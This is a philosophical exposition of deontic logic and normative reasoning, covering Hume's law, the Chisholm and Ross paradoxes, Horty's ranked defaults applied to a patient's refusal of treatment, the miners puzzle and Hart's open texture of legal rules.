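Axioms about eggs and boxes describe what happens when somebody acts, but not whether anybody should act. In the airport problem, the command to walk to the car depended on a wish and on a rule that turned a wish and a plan into a command. Facts about places and cars could replace those two premises only if facts alone can imply what someone ought to do.

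David Hume doubted that a logic could do this in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He noticed that writers on morality begin with what is the case, such as the existence of God or the ways people behave, and then suddenly switch to what "ought" or "ought not" to be. Since "ought" expresses a new relation, he wanted them to explain how it could be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". Philosophers now use the name Hume's law for the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, meaning one about what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted.

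### Prior's tea drinkers

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior defended the law in 1949 and attacked it in a paper of 1960, *The Autonomy of Ethics*. Pigden (2025), in a review of *Barriers to Entailment*, sets out Prior's best-known example as a pair of arguments. One has a single premise:

- Many people in England drink tea.
- So either many people in England drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

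The other uses that conclusion as a premise:

- Not many people in England drink tea.
- Either many people in England drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Both arguments are valid in classical logic, and Hume's law seems to fail whether or not the "either … or" sentence is normative. If it is, the shorter argument derives a normative conclusion from a fact about tea. If it isn't, the longer argument has only descriptive premises, and its conclusion is certainly normative.

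These two steps also led from a contradiction to any sentence at all, so someone who prefers a contradiction-tolerant logic might hope to escape by rejecting the inference in the longer argument. Humberstone, in *A Farewell to Fragility* (2024), gives a version that doesn't need that inference. Suppose that the negation of a non-normative sentence is also non-normative. To save Hume's law from the shorter argument, we must class the "either … or" sentence as non-normative, and therefore its negation as well. That negation entails that it is not the case that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. So this must be non-normative, and so must its own negation, which amounts to "all New Zealanders ought to be shot".

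Gillian Russell defends a restricted version of the law in *How to Prove Hume's Law* and her book *Barriers to Entailment* (2023). Her interpretations contain a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, and mark some of them as "superb". "It ought to be that p" is true if p is true in every superb world. A sentence is normative if, in some interpretation, changing only which worlds are superb can turn it from true to false. She proves that descriptive premises do not entail a normative conclusion unless they guarantee that the conclusion is true whichever worlds are superb.

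To prove this, suppose the premises are true in some interpretation, and we can make the conclusion false by choosing different superb worlds. The premises are descriptive, so they stay true after the change. Since the conclusion is now false, the premises do not entail it.

Prior's shorter argument falls under the exception. If tea-drinking is common in England, the "either … or" sentence is true whatever the norms are, and gives nobody a reason to shoot anyone. Pigden points out that we could replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs" without making the argument invalid. In the longer argument, the premises taken together are normative. If tea-drinking is rare, the "either … or" premise is true only if the norms require the shooting, so the conclusion doesn't follow from facts alone.

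The exception also covers less artificial cases. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". George Mavrodes observed in 1964 that, if so, "Jones cannot reach his neighbors tonight" entails "It is not the case that Jones ought to reach them tonight", so a factual claim entails that Jones lacks an obligation. This is valid in Russell's models, because if there is no possible world where Jones reaches them, there is no such world to choose as superb. More strangely, it is also valid to infer that whatever is true in every possible world is obligatory. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s “Barriers to Implication”*, took that entailment to show that the unrestricted law is false, while Russell accepts the entailment and restricts the law.

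Her theorem leaves open whether moral claims are a kind of fact. Pigden notes that she proves in the same way that claims about the past don't entail claims about the future, and nobody concludes from this that claims about the future are neither true nor false. But the theorem does imply that a store of facts containing no norms can't entail which of the possible actions an agent ought to choose, though it may entail that an action is impossible and so not required.

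### Do norms follow from norms?

The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen raised a different problem in the late 1930s. Entailment is a relation between sentences that can be true or false. A command such as "Shut all the windows" is neither, so it shouldn't be able to entail anything or follow from anything. But if a landlord tells a guest to shut all the windows, and the kitchen has a window, it seems to follow that the guest is to shut the kitchen window. McCarthy had his advice taker make inferences of this sort without commenting on the problem. It deduced the command to walk to the car in the same way as it deduced factual sentences about cars.

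A common reply to Jørgensen's dilemma distinguishes giving a command from describing one. "Shut all the windows" has no truth value, but "The house rules require guests to shut all the windows" is true or false, so a logic can deal with it. But rules can conflict. If one landlord requires the kitchen window to be open and another requires it to be shut, a correct description of their rules includes both requirements. A logic that excludes such conflicts therefore applies only to consistent sets of rules, not to whatever rules people have issued.

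### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic has operators for "it is obligatory that" and "it is permitted that". The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright established it as a branch of symbolic logic in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes the system that became standard, which adds the operator O to propositional logic. Op means "it is obligatory that p". Something is defined as forbidden if its negation is obligatory (O¬p), and as permitted if its negation is not obligatory (¬O¬p, abbreviated Pp).

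To the rules of propositional logic, the system adds two axioms and a rule:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- D: Op → Pp
- If p is provable, then Op is provable.

Logicians call the system KD after its axioms, K and D. Suppose you ought to return a friend's car by noon, and it ought to be the case that, if you return it, you leave the key with it. K then implies that you ought to leave the key. D is the axiom that whatever is obligatory is permitted. It rules out conflicting obligations, so representing them requires a different logic. The system also has a rule that makes every logical truth obligatory, such as that it rains or doesn't rain. The encyclopedia calls this a convenience that few have seriously defended on its merits.

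The semantics resembles Russell's. Relative to any world, some worlds are acceptable. Op is true if p is true in every acceptable world, and Pp is true if p is true in at least one. There must always be at least one acceptable world, which makes D valid, since something true in every acceptable world is then true in at least one. The actual world need not be acceptable, since you may not return the car even though you ought to.

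The logic doesn't determine which worlds are acceptable. Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently rewrote the system in a way that makes this plain. Kanger introduced a constant d, which means that people meet all the relevant normative demands, and defined "p is obligatory" as "necessarily, if d, then p". All the theorems of standard deontic logic follow once we assume that d is possible, but somebody still has to state what the demands are.

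### The letter

In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross drew attention to an awkward inference. Suppose you ought to post a letter, and write p for "you post the letter" and b for "you burn it". Then:

1. Op is a premise.
2. p → (p ∨ b) is provable in propositional logic.
3. O(p → (p ∨ b)) follows from line 2 by the rule.
4. Op → O(p ∨ b) follows from line 3 by K.
5. O(p ∨ b) follows from lines 1 and 4.

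So you ought to post the letter or burn it. This sounds like a choice, and someone who burns the letter seems to have done what was asked.

Defenders of the logic answer that O(p ∨ b) means only that in every acceptable world you post the letter or burn it, which is true because you post it in all of them. It doesn't let you choose between the two, and burning the letter instead of posting it still violates Op. They are right, but a program built on this logic can go wrong. If it deduces O(p ∨ b), stores it as a task, and looks for the easiest way to make p ∨ b true, it may burn the letter. A derived obligation is not a complete instruction, so the program also has to check its plan against the original obligations.

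### Jones and his neighbors

Ross's paradox concerns a conclusion that is true but misleading. Roderick Chisholm, an American philosopher, found a more damaging problem in 1963. He described a man called Jones, whose neighbors need help:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbors.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
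4. Jones doesn't go.

The story is consistent, and none of its four sentences seems to follow from the others. A translation into logic should preserve both features. Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies because another obligation has been violated. Such obligations are common. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the examples of apologizing to a friend one has hurt and paying a fine for an overdue library book.

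Write g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". The translation closest to the English is:

1. Og
2. O(g → t)
3. ¬g → O¬t
4. ¬g

Now we can derive:

5. Og → Ot, from line 2 by K.
6. Ot, from lines 1 and 5.
7. O¬t, from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬O¬t, from line 6 by D.

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, so in classical logic every statement follows from them, including that Jones ought to set fire to his neighbors' house.

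In this translation, O stands in front of the whole conditional in line 2 but only in front of the second half of the one in line 3. We might try giving both conditionals the same form.

If we put O in front in both lines, line 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), which already follows from Og. Jones goes in every acceptable world, so any conditional beginning "if Jones doesn't go" is true in every acceptable world. O(¬g → t) follows in the same way, so the new line 3 doesn't determine whether t or ¬t should hold if Jones doesn't go.

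If we put O in the second half of both conditionals, line 2 becomes g → Ot. This follows from ¬g, because → makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false. But the fact that Jones stays at home is surely no reason to believe that he would have to call ahead if he went.

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | The four sentences contradict each other |
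| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentences 2 and 3 both follow from others |

We could also drop axiom D, so that Ot and O¬t no longer contradict each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why few people accept this. Jones would be obliged both to tell and not to tell, a dilemma that isn't in the story. The remaining rules also imply that if there is any such dilemma, everything is both obligatory and forbidden.

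Even without the contradiction, there is a further problem, which logicians call the pragmatic oddity. Suppose you promise to help a friend on Friday, you ought to apologize on Saturday if you break the promise, and you do break it. Translated in the same way, these sentences entail that you ought both to keep your promise and to apologize for not keeping it.

### Ranking the worlds

Standard deontic logic divides worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Every world where Jones stays at home is unacceptable, so the logic can't distinguish between the things he might do next. The usual solution, which Bengt Hansson proposed in 1969, is to rank worlds from better to worse and to treat conditional obligation as a basic notion. O(q | p) means "given p, it is obligatory that q", and it is true if q is true in all the best worlds among those where p is true. An unconditional obligation Oq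 is true if q is true in all the best worlds overall.

There are four kinds of world in Jones's story, which we can rank like this:

| Rank | Does Jones go? | Does he say he is coming? |
|---|---|---|
| Best | yes | yes |
| Second | yes | no |
| Third | no | no |
| Worst | no | yes |

In the worst worlds, the neighbors wait for help that never arrives. We can now check the four sentences:

1. Og is true, because Jones goes in the best worlds.
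2. O(t | g) is true, because he tells them in the best worlds where he goes.
3. O(¬t | ¬g) is true, because he doesn't tell them in the best worlds where he stays at home.
4. ¬g is true if the actual world is one of the lower two kinds.

All four sentences are true together, so they are consistent. They are also independent. For instance, swapping the two lowest ranks makes only sentence 3 false, and swapping the two highest makes only sentence 2 false.

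This works like circumscription, with the best worlds in place of the minimal models. In both, a conclusion may no longer follow once information is added. For example, Jones ought to tell his neighbors he is coming, but given that he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them that.

### From conditional duties to actual ones

Jones is at home and wants to know whether to phone his neighbors. The natural inference from the fact ¬g and the conditional obligation O(¬t | ¬g) to O¬t is called factual detachment, and it isn't valid in the logic of ranked worlds. Ot is true in the ranking above because Jones tells his neighbors he is coming in the best worlds, and his staying at home doesn't change which worlds are best. The logic does allow deontic detachment, the step from Og and O(t | g) to Ot. So its only unconditional conclusion about the call is that Jones ought to say he is coming, which would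 be the worst thing to do if he stays at home.

We can't simply allow both kinds of detachment, because Ot and O¬t would then both follow and Chisholm's contradiction would return. Some logicians keep factual detachment and give up the other kind. In their view, O(t | g) is about what Jones should do in ideal circumstances, and his circumstances are no longer ideal.

James Forrester's 1984 example is a problem for them. If Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. Suppose he does kill her. Then, by factual detachment, he ought to kill her gently. Killing someone gently entails killing her, so in standard deontic logic he ought to kill her. Doe seems to have acquired a duty to commit murder just because he is going to commit one.

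José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a compromise in 2002. In their system, we can detach an actual obligation only when the condition is settled and it is still open whether the person will do what is required. What people have decided counts toward what is settled. Once you have decided not to help your friend on Friday, you actually ought to apologize, although ideally you ought to keep your promise and not apologize. These conclusions don't contradict each other because the system uses different operators for actual and ideal obligations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the system in detail.

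The encyclopedia objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which one should guide action, since nobody can obey both. It suggests that both are ordinary obligations that apply at different times. You ought to help while you still can, and to apologize once it is too late.

Using time to determine what is settled works for the promise but not for Jones, who has to call before he sets off. When he calls, he could still go, so by this standard he ought to go and to say he's coming. If he calls and then stays at home, he brings about the worst outcome. If a decision is enough to settle the matter, Jones gets better advice: he has decided not to go, so he shouldn't call. But by the same standard, Doe has decided to kill his mother, so he actually ought to do it gently. Anyone who programs a machine to reason about its duties will have to choose whether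 its own plans count as settled facts. If they do, it can replace one duty with another by planning to violate the first. If they don't, it may make promises it isn't going to keep.

### Norms without truth values

In 2000 David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre published input/output logic, which takes Jørgensen's problem seriously. A norm in this logic isn't a sentence and has no truth value. It is a pair (a, x), which we can read as "given a, x is required". Jones's norms are:

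- (⊤, g)
- (g, t)
- (¬g, ¬t)

The sign ⊤ stands for a logical truth, so the norm (⊤, g) always applies. The facts are the input. In the simplest version, we find every norm whose condition follows from the input and collect what those norms require. The output is this collection plus everything it entails. "Given these norms and these facts, x is required" is then an ordinary sentence, and it is true if x is in the output.

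With the input ¬g, the norms (⊤, g) and (¬g, ¬t) apply, so the output is that Jones goes and doesn't tell. This is consistent but of little use to Jones, because the input is that he doesn't go. Other versions feed the output back in as input, which is a form of deontic detachment. Then g triggers (g, t), and the output contains both t and ¬t.

Makinson and van der Torre therefore added a constraint in 2001 that keeps as many norms as possible while the output remains consistent with the facts. The facts rule out what the norm (⊤, g) requires, so we set it aside. The other two norms can stay, and the output is ¬t, which means Jones should not tell his neighbors that he is coming. This gives him the advice that the ranked worlds didn't, but the output no longer shows that he has done anything wrong. To record the violation, a program has to separately compare the facts with the full set of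 norms.

Because the rules for producing the output are separate from the norms, logicians can adopt or reject one pattern of inference at a time. Parent and van der Torre survey such patterns, including deontic detachment and "weakening of the consequent", the step from an obligation to post the letter to an obligation to post or burn it. The simplest version of the logic still allows that step, since it adds everything the requirements entail, but logicians can design a version without it.

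If the set of norms is empty, the output contains only logical truths, however many facts we put in. Similarly, we can't derive advice for Jones from the worlds until somebody has ranked them. A deontic logic can derive normative conclusions from normative premises, but those premises have to come from elsewhere, such as a legislature, an employer or a person's own moral judgment.

The logic derives obligations from bad norms in the same way as from good ones. Suppose Jones's village thinks it polite to promise help whether or not one means to give it, and replaces (¬g, ¬t) with (¬g, t). The same fact about Jones then implies that he ought to tell his neighbors he is on his way.

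## Can a logic settle conflicts between reasons when context changes their force?

Norms that are each sensible can conflict. A doctor ought to respect what patients decide about their own bodies, and also ought to save lives. If a patient refuses a treatment that would save her life, the doctor can't do both. If t stands for "the doctor treats her", the duty to save lives gives Ot, and the duty to respect her decision gives O¬t.

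In KD, the standard deontic logic, these two obligations contradict each other, as Jones's did, because Ot entails ¬O¬t by axiom D. A defender of KD can answer that O means what the doctor ought to do after weighing everything, so one of the two duties must be set aside before anyone formalizes it. But then somebody has to settle the conflict before the logic is of any use.

Dropping axiom D doesn't help much, because the other rules of KD still make everything obligatory once there is a conflict. They let us combine Ot and O¬t into O(t ∧ ¬t), and then derive an obligation to sell the hospital, since a contradiction entails every sentence. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) call this deontic explosion, and a logic that tolerates conflicts has to block it.

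Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science and logician, blocked it in *Values and the Heart's Command* (1973) by restricting the combining step. He gave each possible outcome a score, which is the set of imperatives in force that it fulfills. On his definition, p ought to be the case if some outcome where p is true has a score that isn't included in the score of any outcome where p is false. If the doctor treats the patient, the outcome fulfills only "save her life", and if not, it fulfills only "respect her decision". Neither score includes the other, so Ot and O¬t are both true. O(t ∧ ¬t) is false because no outcome makes t ∧ ¬t true.

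Compatible imperatives still combine. If staff must wear a mask or a visor, and must not wear a visor, they can fulfill both imperatives only by wearing a mask, so they ought to wear a mask.

This describes the doctor's conflict without explosion but doesn't help resolve it. Brink (1994) argues in *Moral conflict and its structure* that an insoluble conflict leaves only one obligation, which is to satisfy one duty or the other. That makes sense for a lifeguard who can reach only one of two swimmers, but for the doctor it amounts to an obligation to treat or not treat, which any choice satisfies.

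### Reasons as ranked defaults

Most conflicts between reasons can be settled, because one reason is stronger or something has cancelled the other. The philosopher John Horty built a logic for such cases on Reiter's default logic, most fully in his book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). He treats a reason as the premise of a default that applies in the situation. For example, a promise to do something is a reason to do it because of a default that people do what they have promised.

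Write X ⇒ Y for the default "if X, then conclude Y, unless something speaks against it", and d < e for "default e is stronger than default d". We guess a set of defaults to rely on and then test the guess. The test, which Horty sets out in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, uses four notions:

- A default is *triggered* if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the defaults in the set.
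- It is *conflicted* if the negation of its conclusion follows from them.
- It is *defeated* if a stronger triggered default has a contrary conclusion.
- It is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A set of defaults is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to it. Like Reiter, Horty also excludes groundless beliefs, so a set may not support itself in a circle. If there were no facts, for example, the default A ⇒ A would be circular because only its own conclusion would support its premise. The stable sets in the examples below are not circular.

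We ought to do what a stable set supports. If there are several stable sets, Horty offers two options. Under the first, we accept an obligation if at least one stable set supports it, so obligations can conflict. If we turn van Fraassen's imperatives into defaults with no premises and no ranking, this option gives the same obligations as his definition. Under the second, we accept an obligation only if every stable set supports it, which rules conflicts out. Thomason (2012), in a review of *Reasons as Defaults*, compares the first option to credulous reasoning and the second to skeptical reasoning.

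Accepting a conclusion because it holds in every stable set can be rash. Horty imagines someone who wants to put a deposit on a yacht but can afford it only if he inherits half a million dollars. Each of his parents has that much. His brother tells him, "Father is leaving his money to me, but Mother is leaving hers to you." His sister tells him that Mother's money is going to her and Father's to him. Both siblings are usually reliable. There are two stable sets, one for each report, and he inherits half a million in both. Yet the reports contradict each other on every detail, so it would be reasonable to suspect that both are wrong.

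Strength alone doesn't cover undercutters, facts that cancel the force of a reason without being reasons for the opposite. Suppose an object looks red. If a reliable friend tells you it isn't red, you have a reason to believe it isn't. If you have taken a drug that makes everything look red, that fact removes your reason to believe the object is red without giving you a reason to believe it isn't. Horty writes Out(d) for "default d is excluded" and requires that an excluded default not be triggered. An undercutter can itself be excluded, for example if you have also taken an antidote to the drug.

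### A patient with a fever

The doctor example below is adapted from one that *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) uses in an experiment with language models. The original includes the refusal and the fever, but no ranking of the reasons and no written refusal.

At first the facts are that the patient refuses the treatment and that it would save her life. There are two defaults, R for the refusal and B for the benefit:

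- R: refuses ⇒ ¬treat
- B: lifesaving ⇒ treat

Without a ranking, {R} and {B} are both stable. Suppose the hospital lets competent adults refuse any treatment, so we add the ranking B < R. Now only {R} is stable, so the doctor ought not to treat her. Both defaults are still triggered, but R defeats B because R is stronger and has the contrary conclusion.

Then a nurse takes the patient's temperature and finds that a high fever has left her severely confused. Her refusal doesn't express a competent decision, so we add the fact that she is confused and a default F:

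- F: confused ⇒ Out(R)

R is now excluded and can't defeat anything, so {B, F} is the only stable set, and the doctor ought to treat her. The fever is not itself a reason for treatment. If the treatment were useless, we would remove the premise that it is lifesaving, and no default would support either treating or not treating her.

Finally, her sister arrives with a document in which the patient, while healthy and competent, refused this treatment in advance. We add that fact, a default W for the written refusal, and another ranking, B < W:

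- W: wrote ⇒ ¬treat

F excludes R but not W, so the stable set is {F, W}, and the doctor ought not to treat her after all.

| New information | What somebody had to add besides the facts | Stable set | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses a lifesaving treatment | R, B and B < R | {R} | don't treat |
| A fever has confused her | F | {B, F} | treat |
| She refused in writing while competent | W and B < W | {F, W} | don't treat |

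The verdict changes twice, and we never have to delete or rewrite an earlier line. This is the elaboration tolerance that McCarthy wanted. But the logic didn't supply any of the entries in the second column. Until somebody added F, the patient's confusion had no effect on the verdict.

There is also more than one way to make each addition. Instead of W, we could have copied the antidote example and written a default that excludes F:

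- W′: wrote ⇒ Out(F)

That reinstates R, and the verdict is the same. The two versions differ if the patient has a fever but says nothing about treatment. R then has no premise to trigger it, so under W′ the document has no effect and the doctor ought to treat her. Under W, the document is a reason in its own right and the doctor ought not to treat her. W seems better, since a document signed last year can't make today's confused refusal competent. Both versions are equally good logic, so this judgment depends on our understanding of what such documents are for.

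### Is a finite list of principles enough?

Further facts may change how much weight the document deserves. The patient may have written it when the only treatment was a dangerous operation, and now there are tablets. She may also have told her sister last week that she had read about the tablets and still didn't want them.

Jonathan Dancy, a British philosopher, thinks that moral reasons behave like this in general. A consideration that counts in favor of an act in one situation may count against it, or not count at all, in another. Philosophers call this view holism about reasons. In one of Dancy's examples, you have borrowed a book from a friend, which is normally a reason to return it to him but may be no reason at all if you learn that he stole it from the library. In another, someone has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, so the fact that something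 looks red becomes a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy uses holism to argue for particularism, the view that moral judgment doesn't depend on principles and that no finite set of them would cover every case.

Holism, the view that a reason's force can change with context, doesn't by itself show that morality has no principles. Suppose the only moral principle were to cause as little suffering as possible. The fact that an act is truthful would then count for it in some situations and against it in others. A particularist can reply that the force of suffering as a reason also changes with context, but that is a further claim that needs its own examples.

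Horty gave a similar answer in a 2007 paper, also called *Reasons as Defaults*, which applies his logic to Dancy's argument. In the patient's case, her refusal is a reason before we learn of the fever and stops being one afterwards, as holism requires, yet general defaults produce both results. The logic can also handle Dancy's color drug, by excluding the default from "looks red" to "red" and adding a default from "looks red, and you took the drug" to "blue".

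Particularism also has trouble explaining why some considerations matter so much more often than others. If anything can be a reason in a suitable context, then pain and the color of someone's shoelaces seem to have the same standing. Some particularists answer that only some considerations are reasons by default. McKeever and Ridge (2007) argue in *Turning on Default Reasons* that nearly every way of drawing this distinction is either implausible or unhelpful to particularists.

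The philosopher Pekka Väyrynen offers a different reply. He outlined a defense of moral principles in *Particularism and Default Reasons* (2004) and later replaced the outline with a theory of hedged principles. A hedged principle refers to whatever explains why a consideration is normally a reason, and it applies only where that explanation holds, so it does not list its exceptions. For our patient, the principle might be that a refusal counts against treatment, provided that it expresses the patient's own competent decision. This principle covers both the fever and the document, and it would also cover cases not yet mentioned, such as concussion and drunkenness.

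A finite list of hedged principles might be true of every case, but somebody still has to decide whether a given refusal expresses the patient's own competent decision. If she is slightly feverish and understands most of what the doctor tells her, the principle doesn't settle whether her refusal qualifies. Hedging answers the claim that no finite set of principles is true, but it doesn't give a program a way to judge her competence from a temperature chart and a conversation.

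Horty's logic shows that holism is compatible with general principles, which refutes the argument that holism rules them out. It leaves the claim about finiteness open, because it doesn't show that any particular list of principles is long enough. Formalizing one case after another gives us no evidence that the real verdicts follow from a short list, because the logic can reproduce any verdict. For example, if somebody insists that patients with brown shoelaces must always have treatment, we can write that as a default and rank it above the rest.

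A fairer test would be to write the defaults, stop adding to them, and compare their verdicts with people's judgments on cases someone else chose. Our patient's defaults would fail this test at each step. R and B alone give the wrong verdict once we learn of the fever, and R, B and F give the wrong one once we see the document. But the example was built to produce these failures, so we can't infer from it how a serious attempt would do.

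Particularists haven't proved their view either. People learn to make moral judgments from a finite number of examples, and Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that there must therefore be a pattern for them to learn. That is plausible, but the pattern may be one that nobody can write down as principles, like the one a reader uses to tell which kite goes back to the store.

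### Ten miners

So far the doctor has known all the relevant facts. But what someone ought to do also depends on what they don't know. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) shows this with a puzzle that goes back to Donald Regan and Derek Parfit. Ten miners are together in shaft A or shaft B, and we don't know which. Water is about to flood both shafts, and we have only enough sandbags to block one. If we block one, all the water goes into the other.

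| Action | If the miners are in A | If the miners are in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | all saved | all drown |
| Block shaft B | all drown | all saved |
| Block neither | one drowns | one drowns |

Nearly everyone agrees that we ought to block neither shaft. If the two locations are equally likely, this saves nine miners, compared with an average of five for blocking a shaft. Blocking A becomes the better bet only when we are more than 90 percent sure that the miners are in A. But there is an argument for a different conclusion:

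1. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A.
2. If the miners are in B, we ought to block B.
3. They are in A or in B.
4. So either we ought to block A, or we ought to block B.

Each premise seems true, and the argument seems valid. A shorter argument is even stranger. If we ought to block neither shaft, then it isn't the case that we ought to block A, so by premise 1 the miners are not in A. Likewise, by premise 2, they are not in B.

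The rescuers can't use an "ought" that depends on facts they don't know. If we ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, known and unknown, then the rescuers ought to block the shaft the miners are in, and "block neither" is false. But they don't know which shaft that is. Kolodny and MacFarlane add the example of a blind intersection on a country road. There is very probably no car coming, so speeding through is very probably the best choice in light of all the facts, but nobody should do it.

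If "ought" depends instead on what the person acting knows, premises 1 and 2 are false, and we can't make sense of advice. Suppose somebody who knows that the miners are in A tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block A." The adviser is disagreeing with the rescuers, not reporting what their evidence supports. Two senses of "ought" wouldn't be enough, because an adviser may know more than the rescuers and still not know everything. An expert on water flow might know that the walls will give way in a way that makes blocking A the safe choice, without knowing where the miners are.

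### Context as part of the logic

The linguist Angelika Kratzer developed the standard formal treatment of this kind of dependence on context. She gives "ought" a single meaning and lets context supply a body of information and a set of ideals, such as a country's laws or a person's goals. The information determines the possible worlds under consideration, and the ideals rank them. A world is at least as good as another if it satisfies every ideal that the other satisfies. "It ought to be that p" is true if p is true in all the best worlds under consideration. An if-clause adds its content to the information.

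This explains how the same sentence can be true in one conversation and false in another. "The doctor ought to treat her" may be false when the ideals come from the law on consent and true when they come from the goal of keeping patients alive. The ranking resembles van Fraassen's scores, but Kratzer requires p to be true in all the best worlds, whereas van Fraassen requires only one suitable outcome. If the ideals include both treating and not treating the patient, neither is obligatory on Kratzer's account.

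A straightforward application to the miners gives the wrong answer. Given our information, the miners are in shaft A in some possible worlds and in shaft B in others. If the ideal is to save everyone, the best worlds are those where we happen to block the right shaft. We block a shaft in all of these worlds, so it follows that we ought to block one.

To avoid this, the ranking must depend on the information as well. Wolfgang Schwarz describes one way to do this, which is to give each world the expected value of the action we take in it. If we measure value by the number of miners saved, the ranking changes as follows:

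| Action in the world | Both shafts equally likely | Assuming they are in A |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 5 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 5 | 0 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

Given our actual information, the best worlds are those where we block neither shaft. Once we assume the miners are in A, the best worlds are those where we block A, so premise 1 is true as well.

Kolodny and MacFarlane also let the ranking change with the information, and they accept the surprising consequence that modus ponens, the rule that leads from p and "if p, then q" to q, is invalid for conditionals like "if the miners are in A, we ought to block A". Suppose the miners are in fact in A. Then that conditional and "the miners are in A" are both true, but "we ought to block A" is false, because the rescuers don't know that the miners are in A. In practice the rule usually works, because people apply it to things they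 know. If the rescuers find out that the miners are in A, they ought to block A.

Charlow (2013) doubts that this is the central issue, arguing in *What we know and what to do* that the puzzle arises for many accounts of "if" and that solving it requires rethinking how information affects the ranking of choices. Carr's *The If P, Ought P Problem* discusses another problem that if-clauses raise for Kratzer's account. If we consider only worlds where p is true, then p is true in the best of them, so "If you rob the bank, you ought to rob the bank" comes out true, whatever the law requires.

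Horty's defaults avoid the miners argument because a default with the premise "the miners are in A" isn't triggered when we know only that they are in A or in B. But the defaults don't support blocking neither shaft unless somebody adds one that does, and that person must first calculate how many miners each option would save on average. Suppose that leaving both shafts open would drown six miners instead of one. Blocking neither would then save four miners instead of nine, while blocking one would still save five on average. The order of outcomes would still be all saved, some saved, none saved, so a ranking that records only which outcome is better can't distinguish the two cases.

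### Where do priorities come from?

Horty mentions four sources of priorities: specificity, reliability, authority and our own reasoning. Specificity is the easiest to get from the rules themselves. Penguins, for example, are a narrower class than birds. Specificity doesn't help the doctor, because neither "refuses" nor "lifesaving" is narrower than the other. The priority B < R came from a hospital's policy, which is a kind of authority.

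Horty writes priorities as sentences that defaults can support, so a program can reason about them. The law might support B < R, meaning that R outranks B, while a religious hospital's rules might support R < B. A further default could rank the law above the hospital's rules, so that the program derives B < R. That default also needs a source, and eventually the program relies on a ranking that somebody put in rather than one it derived.

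Even a complete ranking leaves questions open. Suppose a reason for doing something is weaker than a reason against it, and a third consideration excludes the reason against. Does the weaker reason now win? Horty gives two cases with exactly this form:

- A captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel tells him to ignore the major. The soldier should obey the captain.
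- A mathematician announces a proof of a conjecture, a more reliable one announces a proof that it is false, and a third, more reliable still, warns that the second is too unreliable to trust. We shouldn't believe the first one either, since he is even less reliable.

In Horty's logic, the weaker reason wins in both cases. We have to add a sentence that excludes every default weaker than an excluded one to get the right answer about the mathematicians. So someone must know whether the ranking represents military rank or reliability.

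Reasons can also add up. Perhaps neither the benefit to the patient nor the fact that she has small children outweighs her written refusal, but the two together do. Nair and Horty (2014) treat this as a separate topic in *The Logic of Reasons*. The definition of defeat given above compares defaults one at a time, so W would defeat any number of weaker reasons. We could add a default for each combination and rank it separately, but ten reasons have 1,023 combinations. Adding up strengths wouldn't always be right either. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go for a run, but rain is welcome on a hot day.

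Thomason points out that the defaults for an explicit body of regulations may come from a legislature. A person has to learn them, and Thomason doubts that anyone has even the beginnings of a good theory of how this happens. Suppose a medical student believes that doctors should respect refusals, and then watches a senior doctor treat a patient who has refused. The student might conclude that the rule is wrong, that another reason was stronger, or that something had undercut the refusal. The observation fits all three explanations, but each would lead to a different verdict on some later patient.

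## What happens when laws and traffic rules are turned into logic?

Laws and traffic rules should be the easiest practical knowledge to put into formal logic. Legislatures have already written them down and tried to make them definite, while nobody has written down everything people know about eggs or kites. Statutes also supply norms, which no set of facts entails. Someone who translates a statute still has to decide which things its words apply to and which exceptions it allows.

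### Vehicles in the park

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, observed that the rule plainly covers cars, but that it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. We can write it as a formula:

- vehicle(x) → ¬allowed(x, park)

The formula doesn't settle whether roller skates are vehicles. Some interpretations of it include them and others don't, and the logic gives no basis for choosing between these interpretations.

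Hart described general rules as having a core of clear cases and a penumbra of doubtful ones. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this feature open texture. Even careful lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Lawmakers who ban vehicles from a park have decided that quiet there matters more than the convenience of driving through it, but not whether it matters more than a child's fun with an electric toy car. If that case comes up, a judge has to consider the purpose of the rule and make a choice.

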